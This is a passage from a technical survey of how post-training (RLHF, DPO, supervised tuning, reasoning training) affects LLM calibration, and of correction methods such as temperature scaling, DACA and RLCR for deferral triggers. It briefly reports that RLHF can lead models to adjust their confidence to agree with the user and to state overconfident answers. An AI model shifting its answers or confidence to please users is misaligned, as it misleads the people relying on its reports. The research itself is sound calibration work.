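| A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for these corrections | Proved, including a version for approximate calibration |
| Pretraining leaves a base model with no easily learned correction that would lower its loss | Assumed, with support from a related theorem |
| These corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict the meaning of its own answer | Proved only in a weaker form: a small circuit could compute them |

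The last step is necessary because the model writes one token at a time. To make an answer of "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, which may be "It" or "The". The right change depends on how likely each opening is to end in "Paris". The proof shows that a small addition to the model could compute the change if given these probabilities, but not that training would produce that addition.

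Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a base model should be calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict its own distribution of answers before writing the first token. It doesn't have to predict which answer is right. A model may be unable to name the composer of a piece but still predict that it will write "Haydn" in 60% of samples and "Mozart" in 40%.

### Testing the prediction

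Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The trivia and factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and the mathematics problems came from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE, which averages over nearby confidence values instead of grouping them into bins.

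Nearly all the base models, including models with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered with a short phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The theory does not predict good calibration after reinforcement learning or preference optimization, which use a different loss, and many of the models tuned this way were overconfident.

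Chain-of-thought reasoning broke the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even though often only a small majority of samples, or less than half, agreed on it. If 30 of 50 samples agree on an answer, the confidence is 0.60, even if such answers are right nearly every time. A trigger that treated 0.60 as the probability of being correct would defer many correct answers.

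The theory attributes this to the model's inability to predict its final answer before it has done the working. To test that explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues gave five sizes of Qwen2.5 a small amount of extra training on GSM8K to output the distribution of final answers without any working. For each of the three answer styles, they compared how well each model learned to do this with the original model's calibration error. The models that could predict their answers well were also well calibrated. The poorly calibrated ones were those using chain of thought and the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This supports the explanation, but the test covers only 15 combinations of model size and answer style, from one model family on one set of problems.

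Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about long reasoning. They tested tuned and reasoning models on science and mathematics questions, with ten samples per prompt, and found that agreement among the final answers was well calibrated. However, one of their main measures was the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This can be high even when every point lies above the diagonal, so agreement can rank answers well and still give the wrong probabilities. Their models and questions also differed from those of Nakkiran and colleagues, so a developer using a reasoning model should draw the diagram for that model.

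The positive results for base models apply to the share of samples with the same meaning. They may not carry over to the probability of a single text, which covers only one wording. Generating 50 samples to compute a confidence score for every user's question would also take a lot of compute.

### One question, or a new kind of question

Calibration describes an average over a set of questions, so it does not show which answers are wrong, and it may not hold for smaller groups within the set. In the example with billing and legal questions, the score of 0.80 matched the accuracy only because the two kinds were equally common. If legal questions rose to 80% of the total, accuracy would fall to 71% with no change in the model or its scores.

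Calibration may also fail on questions unlike those in the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around human misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory, but they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they could see the answer options, so any failure may depend on the question format.

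A score learned from labelled data can fail in the same way, as TRACE+ did on a new task. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, its predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but they were uniformly low on a story-completion task, with a Brier score of 0.431. Adding that task and two others to the training data reduced the Brier score to 0.108.

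## How preference tuning and reinforcement learning change the probabilities

GPT-4 became less well calibrated after post-training, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. On a subset of the multiple-choice test MMLU, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually through supervised tuning on example responses followed by preference tuning or other reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures cover one model and one test, and outsiders could not easily repeat the comparison because the GPT-4 base model was not public.

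### Tuning and the chat template

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a similar comparison on MMLU with six open-weight models whose base versions are available. They separated two changes that usually come together. Post-training changes the model's weights, and a deployed assistant's chat template changes its input by marking which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. They gave each base model the question as plain text, then gave the tuned version the same plain text, and finally gave the tuned version the question in the template.

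| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027, so tuning caused more than four-fifths of the increase. Accuracy improved at the same time, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 more with the template. The effect on ECE varied widely between models, roughly doubling it for Llama 3.1 70B and raising it almost sevenfold for Gemma 3 4B.

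Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four answer options, but the result for Gemma 3 4B looks more like a top-choice ECE. Gemma was right 58% of the time. A model with that accuracy that was always certain would have a top-choice ECE of 0.42, but only about 0.21 over all four options. The comparison between columns holds either way, but a developer shouldn't compare these figures directly with all-option results from other papers.

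The template also marks who wrote an answer. In a second experiment, the same researchers showed each model an answer option, either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 0.16 higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 0.08.

### Errors above a fixed threshold

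The ECE averages over all answers, while a deferral system's error rate depends only on the answers above its threshold. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted those errors for five pairs of base and tuned models on about 22,000 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table shows the effect a threshold of 0.95 would have, calculated from their counts.

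| Model | Answered, base | Answered, tuned | Wrong among answered, base | Wrong among answered, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 25% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9% | 31% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 25% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 8% | 24% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 13% | 39% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

With the base models, the error rate among answers with a probability above 0.95 never exceeded the 5% a developer might expect. With the tuned models, it was between 10% and 25%. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors rose 10 to 35 times. The number of confident right answers also rose, so the error rate above the threshold rose by a smaller factor, between three and ten.

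Some of the increase may come from the prompts. The base models saw worked examples and the tuned models did not. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate, whereas tuning raised accuracy in the MMLU comparison. Huang and colleagues gave three tuned models the plain prompts as well. Qwen3 8B made 92 confident errors as a base model, 378 when tuned and given plain prompts, and 924 when tuned and given the chat template. Across the three models, tuning with plain prompts produced only 15% to 51% of the full increase, so the counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the weights cause most of the overconfidence. The counts also vary between experiments, and the tuned Qwen3 8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison.

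The template therefore seems to matter more for free text than for multiple choice. One possible reason is that the template leads to longer replies, in which near-certain tokens dilute any uncertainty about the fact itself.

### How a reward changes the odds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the new model π close to a reference model π_ref, usually the version from before this stage. For each prompt, training tries to maximise:

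J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. The best possible model is:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into J:

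J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so J is highest at π*. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows which way the probabilities move.

Reinforcement learning with a reference model cannot raise the probability of a response that has zero probability under that model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) therefore describes this kind of training as redistributing the probability that the pretrained model already assigns. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, starts from the same objective.

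For two answers a and b, Z cancels and only the difference in reward matters:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first answer's average reward is 0.6 and the second's is 0.4, a gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by e², or about 7.4. This raises the odds from 1.5 to 11.1 and the probability from 60% to 92%. Training has added no information about which answer is right, so the first answer is still right only 60% of the time.

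This can happen even when no one rewards confidence, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. The strength of the penalty, β, determines how far the probability moves. The same gap of 0.2 would raise the 60% answer to 69% if β were 0.5, and to 99% if β were 0.05.

### When tuning acts like a temperature

In one special case, this training has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the reward is a constant c times the reference model's own log-probability, the best model becomes:

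π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β)

For a one-token answer, this is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of β / (β + c). If β is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the temperature is one-sixth, so dividing the resulting logits by six would undo the change for every question.

Real rewards don't follow this rule exactly. The table uses three starting probabilities for one of two answers, with β at 0.1. The last two columns assume a fixed bonus of 0.2 for something unrelated to correctness, such as a style that the reward model scores higher.

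| Before training | Temperature of 1/6 | Reward for being right | Style bonus for this answer | Style bonus for the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.55 |

Rewarding correct answers has nearly the same effect as changing the temperature. It inflates the probabilities but keeps their order, so a developer could still find a deferral threshold that works. A bonus for style can reverse the order. For example, an answer that starts at 0.50 and receives the bonus rises to 0.88, while an answer that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.55 if its rival receives the bonus. No single temperature can correct this, because the necessary correction differs between questions.

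Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs of both effects in Llama 3.1 8B, reported in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. They compared the answer probabilities of the base and tuned versions at each layer. When both versions chose the same answer to an MMLU question, the probabilities were similar through the intermediate layers, but the tuned model's final confidence was higher. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. The higher confidence in shared answers resembles a temperature change, but the change of answer can't be explained that way, because temperature never changes which answer is most likely.

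### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about which part of post-training harms calibration most. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the harm to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. The formula for π* shows how this can happen. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, and the difference between two rewards represents the log of the odds that people prefer the first response. If 60% of people prefer it, the difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that was evenly split would then choose the preferred response 98% of the time, although only 60% of people prefer it.

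Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Three models tuned with DPO had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20 on questions from three multiple-choice datasets, but this evidence is indirect and is also consistent with other explanations. Poor calibration was also part of the reason they chose these models. The official Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with decent calibration in their tests.

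Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence by continuing DPO for much longer than usual. For each pair, DPO minimises:

L = −ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and Δ measures how far training has moved the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so if each pair has a single label, nothing in the loss tells the model to stop. After one pass through the data, a tuned Mistral 7B made 1,630 confident errors and was right 47.6% of the time. After eight passes, it made 2,409 confident errors and its accuracy was 43.8%. The ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.391. The same treatment did not cause runaway growth in Qwen3 8B, so the effect also depends on the starting model.

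Another explanation is that reward models give higher rewards to responses that state high confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of responses that were identical except for the attached confidence score. Every model tested tended to reward the high-confidence version more, though to varying degrees. Models trained with RLHF also stated too much confidence on five datasets.

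This is good evidence about stated confidence, but weaker evidence about token probabilities. A reward for confident wording makes "It opened in 1912" more likely than "I think it opened in 1912", without necessarily making 1912 more likely than 1915. The reward could still distort a deferral score by removing hedged openings that would have lowered the average token probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that RLHF can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. A deferral trigger could then fail when a user suggests a wrong answer.

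Supervised tuning can cause overconfidence even though it uses no reward signal. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether Llama 3 8B already knew the answer, then tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown questions. With known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown questions accuracy and confidence rose together. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better after training on unknown questions, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77.

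This probably happens because supervised tuning gives every training answer a target probability of 1, so a model that already answers correctly can lower its training loss further only by becoming more certain. Removing the questions the model already answers correctly does not reliably fix the problem. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on another.

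### Supervised tuning and DPO in one family of models

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning only, and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, since supervised tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. They measured confidence by repeated sampling, as in their other tests. The comparison covers only one family of models.

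*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a similar account. A well-calibrated supervised model gives each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs in the training data. Reinforcement learning instead shifts the probabilities toward the answers that earn the most reward, which makes the model overconfident even when one answer is only slightly better than another.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tests whether rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to be less certain when it is likely to be wrong. It uses GRPO, a method that samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score better than the others. GRPO made the models more accurate but left them overconfident, while supervised tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

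The study attributes the failure to the responses that GRPO had to choose from. In almost all the responses sampled from the starting model, the token that gave the final decision had a probability very close to 1, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning can only favour some sampled responses over others, so it had almost no cautious responses to reinforce.

These results suggest that preference tuning and reinforcement learning cause most of the loss of calibration, and that supervised tuning adds to it when the data repeat what the model has already learned. The official tuned models in the MMLU comparison had been through several stages, so their ECE doesn't isolate the effect of each stage.

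### Training for reasoning

In reasoning models, confidence can be informative at one point in a response and misleading at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same set of mathematics problems.

- Supervised tuning taught it to imitate correct solutions by a larger model.
- Reinforcement learning, using GRPO, rewarded it for right final answers.
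- On-policy distillation had it write its own solutions and trained it to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

They measured top-k confidence at three stages. Before the reasoning, they checked whether confidence at the first position predicted which problems the model would solve. They counted a problem as solved if the most common answer among many attempts was right. During the reasoning, they stopped solutions whose confidence fell too low. After the reasoning, they compared a vote among the most confident tenth of the solutions with a vote among all of them. The table gives averages over four sets of competition and school mathematics problems.

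| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learned model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. Its AUROC was 0.320, well below the chance level of 0.5, and it scored below chance on all four sets of problems. A system that deferred low-confidence problems would therefore have tended to defer those the model would solve and keep those it would fail. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.68, better than the distilled model's, but a developer would need labelled cases to know to reverse it.

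After the reasoning, the same model's confidence was the most useful of the four. Its confidence was similar for correct and incorrect solutions at the start, then diverged once the model had chosen an approach. The distilled model's confidence was informative early on, but later in the reasoning it became higher for incorrect solutions than for correct ones.

The supervised model kept a fairly steady gap in confidence between correct and incorrect solutions throughout, which made its confidence useful for stopping bad solutions early. On the 2024 AIME problems, early stopping raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens. The gap was too small for choosing among finished solutions, and filtering them by confidence lowered accuracy by more than five points.

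Li and colleagues then measured confidence only over the part of the reasoning where it had been reliable for each model. For the reinforcement-learned model, they used the last 40% of each solution, and a vote among the most confident 5% of solutions reached 63.5% accuracy. For the distilled model, they used the first 60%, which raised the accuracy of a vote among the most confident 10% from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% from a vote among all solutions. They chose these ranges using results on the 2024 AIME problems, which were also part of the test, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

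The study covers only mathematics and one fairly small model that was already instruction-tuned. The votes also compare solutions to the same problem, whereas a deferral system usually compares answers to different questions. The differences are still large enough that a developer shouldn't carry over a rule such as "average the confidence over the whole response" from one reasoning model to another. The developer can plot confidence against position separately for right and wrong responses, and check that confidence is higher for the right ones in the part of the response the trigger uses.

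### Whether the probabilities still rank answers

Deferral needs scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, and miscalibrated probabilities can still do that. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using the probability of the chosen letter as the score. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The score separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 tests for the ten most accurate models, and in 20 of 40 for the other four.

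AUROC rose with accuracy across the 14 models (correlation 0.83), but calibration error had no clear relationship with accuracy. Plaut and colleagues expect better models to have better-ranked probabilities but not better-calibrated ones, as long as developers keep training them in the same way. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. The comparison doesn't include their base versions, so it shows that tuned models can rank their answers, but not how much of that ability they lost in tuning.

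The counts from Huang and colleagues allow a similar check on some newer models. Across the five tuned models, 11% to 26% of answers scored at or above 0.95 were wrong, compared with 66% to 78% of those scored below. Simply splitting the answers at 0.95 would give an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77. The full range of scores should normally do better because it also ranks answers within each group. Zhou and colleagues' pooled results for recent reasoning models are consistent with these findings.

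In Huang and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones, barely better than chance. When they drew ten new answers to the questions that tuned models had got confidently wrong, 68% of the errors repeated the same false name. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and dropped unlikely tokens, which makes repeats more common. Agreement in meaning did far better than chance in Gabriel and Wang's test on the same two question sets, so the failure may not be general. Developers who plan to rely on repeated sampling should test it on the tuned model they will deploy, at the temperature they will use.

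Tuning can also confine the useful differences between probabilities to a narrow range near 1. Software that rounds both 0.9990 and 0.9999 to 1.00 would create a tie, which could lower the AUROC. A trigger should therefore store logprobs at full precision and round them only for display.

Plaut and colleagues also tested whether the ranking was good enough to act on. They used 20 labelled questions to choose a threshold for each model, and had the model abstain when its probability fell below that threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2. The table gives each model's average points per 100 questions, accuracy and AUROC.

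| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Points, always answering | Points, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | −78.5 | −6.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

The weakest models get much of their gain by answering very few questions, since a model that always abstains scores 0. Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are a better comparison because their accuracy was similar. Mixtral scored higher when both answered every question, but abstention raised its score by only 8.7 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose probabilities ranked its answers better, gained 25.3 points and finished well ahead.

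## Correcting miscalibrated probabilities, and what to use instead

Remedies for miscalibration differ mainly in the access they need. Some require only logprobs and labelled answers, while others require the model's weights. A developer with neither can sample several answers or ask the model how confident it is. Most remedies bring the scores closer to the actual probability that an answer is correct, but fewer improve how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, which determines how many errors a deferral trigger can catch.

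### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised for neural networks, corrects every case with a single number T. The developer fits T on a calibration set of labelled cases, then divides all logits by it before applying softmax. This T changes only the recorded probabilities, so the software can go on generating answers at its usual temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that logprobs are enough if the logits are unavailable. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result:

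qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a calibration set has ten questions with four options each, and a tuned model gives the options probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 every time. The top option is right six times, the second twice, and the third and fourth once each. The best temperature T minimises the average surprisal of the right options.

| T | Top option | Second | Third | Fourth | Average surprisal |
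|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.15 |

The best value of T is about 2.3, which lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, matching the actual accuracy. The chosen option stays the same at any T. In a real calibration set, the probabilities differ from question to question, so a single T is a compromise.

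Finding T is easy, because the average surprisal has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one calibration question wrong. If it gets them all right, the surprisal keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit makes every answer look certain. This can easily happen with a small calibration set. A model that is right 97% of the time has more than a one-in-five chance of answering 50 questions correctly in a row. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing the problem by keeping T at 1 or above.

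Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF model on several different tasks. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could fix.

### Why the correction catches no more errors

Free-text scores, such as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, have no list of options to rescale. The developer can instead use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled cases:

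q = σ(a ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)

where s is the original score and σ is the logistic function. As long as a is positive, a higher s always gives a higher q. If the formula turns 0.97 into 0.85, a threshold of 0.85 on the corrected scores defers exactly the same cases as a threshold of 0.97 on the original ones. The same holds for any increasing function of a single score. The AUROC and the error rate at each level of coverage don't change. The correction brings the number closer to the true odds, but it cannot move a wrong answer below a right one.

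With three or more options, temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by top probability, because the scaled value also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which one case has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and another has 0.40 and three of 0.20. At a temperature of 0.3, the top probability becomes 0.59 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, so their order reverses. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) concludes that too few cases change places for this to improve deferral much.

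A correction can improve the ranking if it uses information that the score lacks. In the earlier example, the billing and legal questions all had a confidence of 0.80. Correcting the two groups separately gives scores of 0.95 and 0.65 and raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73. Each group needs enough labelled cases to fit a separate correction.

### A separate temperature for each token

A single temperature applies equally to the name in an answer and the words around it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small extra layer to predict a temperature for each token from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it uses to compute the logits. The layer learned to keep the probability high where the model's top token matched the training text and to flatten the distribution where it didn't. The table gives the ECE for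 Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Test | Uncorrected | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The comparison puts the single temperature at a disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues fitted both methods on general instructions and responses. A temperature fitted to labelled trivia questions would probably do better on trivia. The per-token method's extra flexibility can also make results worse. With Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the two methods had nearly the same ECE, but the per-token method had a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185), which suggests that it separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The models tested are several generations old, and the per-token method needs hidden states, which APIs do not return.

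### Using the base model in place of labels

Labels are expensive in fields such as medicine, where an expert has to check each answer. Base models are usually better calibrated than tuned ones, so a base model's probabilities can sometimes replace the labels. The developer runs both models on unlabelled questions and chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

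Luo, Wang and colleagues found in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) that adjusting the tuned model's temperature to match the base model's probabilities makes the tuned model underconfident when the two often disagree. Suppose the tuned model chooses B with a probability of 0.97, while the base model prefers C and gives B only 0.20. Tuned models are usually more accurate, so 0.20 probably understates the chance that B is right. Trying to match that 0.20 pushes the temperature up, in some cases without limit.

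Their method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. It reduced the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, while fitting the temperatures to labels reduced it only to 0.098. Fitting to labels may have worked less well because each of the 57 subjects had its own temperature, fitted on a small set. The base model can also come from another developer. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

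Questions on which both models agree are likely to be easier than average, so a temperature fitted to them may not suit the rest. In January 2026, Luo and colleagues published Dual-Align, which also uses the questions on which the models disagree. It finds the layer where the two models' answer probabilities separate most sharply. It then measures how evenly the logit of the chosen answer is spread over the later layers, and adjusts the temperature to make this spread similar in both models. This comparison gets more weight on questions where the models separate more sharply. The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions.

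| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

Temperatures fitted to labels reduced calibration error to 0.015 for the Llama model and 0.023 for the Qwen model, so labels are still the better choice for a developer who has enough of them. Dual-Align needs access to the internal layers of both the pre-trained and post-trained models, so it works only with open weights, while DACA needs only output probabilities. Both methods produce a single temperature, so neither much improves the ranking of answers by confidence.

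### Fine-tuning for calibration

A developer who can change the weights can train the model further. Xiao and colleagues took four models already tuned with RLHF or DPO and trained them to give the right letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. They measured top-choice ECE on new questions from those datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions absent from the training data.

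| Model | Same datasets: uncorrected | One temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC-Challenge: uncorrected | One temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

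On the familiar datasets, fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. It beat temperature scaling for every model on those datasets, but on ARC-Challenge it was clearly better for two models and no better for the other two. Accuracy rose by one to four points on the familiar datasets, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of general response quality.

Further training for accuracy eventually conflicts with calibration. Xiao and colleagues consider the highest accuracy an architecture can reach while perfectly calibrated. Below that accuracy, in the "calibratable regime", a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable regime", some calibration error is unavoidable. They do not know how to calculate the boundary for a given architecture, so a developer can only watch for a rise in ECE as training continues.

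To reach the non-calibratable regime, they trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers. They also added a penalty that groups questions by confidence, measures the accuracy in each group and pulls the confidence toward it. For three of the models, accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from about 63% to between 83% and 85%, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.10. But these models were no more accurate on ARC-Challenge than those trained on the answers alone. Training on the penalty alone produced an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%, the rate expected from random guessing among four options.

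### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning harms calibration partly because the usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes a confidence q with each answer, and the reward is:

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it comes to p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model gives a confidence of 0.6, and only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because p² grows with p, the model also earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

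*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty is a squared error rather than a logarithm. With a logarithmic penalty, the same answer, which is 60% likely to be correct, would earn about −0.07 on average, even with a confidence of 0.6. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

RLCR trains the confidence the model writes out, but the model's token probabilities may stay miscalibrated. *SanSi* (2026) applies a similar idea to the probabilities themselves, in a model that chooses among fixed options. The reward is c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the option it sampled. An option with a probability of 0.9 that is right 60% of the time earns −0.3 on average, so training lowers that probability. In three runs, the ECE was 0.064 to 0.093, compared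 with 0.079 to 0.100 for supervised training, and accuracy was similar. Reinforcement learning therefore need not damage calibration if the reward penalizes high confidence.

RLCR rewards calibration, but deferral depends more on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, therefore reward the ranking directly. Their method, RLSR, sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives larger weights to the more confident ones. In a batch of five, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. The model gains an answer's weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong, so the penalty for an error is over ten times larger for the most confident answer than for the least confident.

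RLSR gave lower error rates than RLCR at the same coverage, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. RLSR's reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so developers who want to read them as probabilities may still have to recalibrate them. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Repeated sampling

When an API returns no logprobs or hides the model's reasoning, the developer can use agreement among repeated answers as the confidence.

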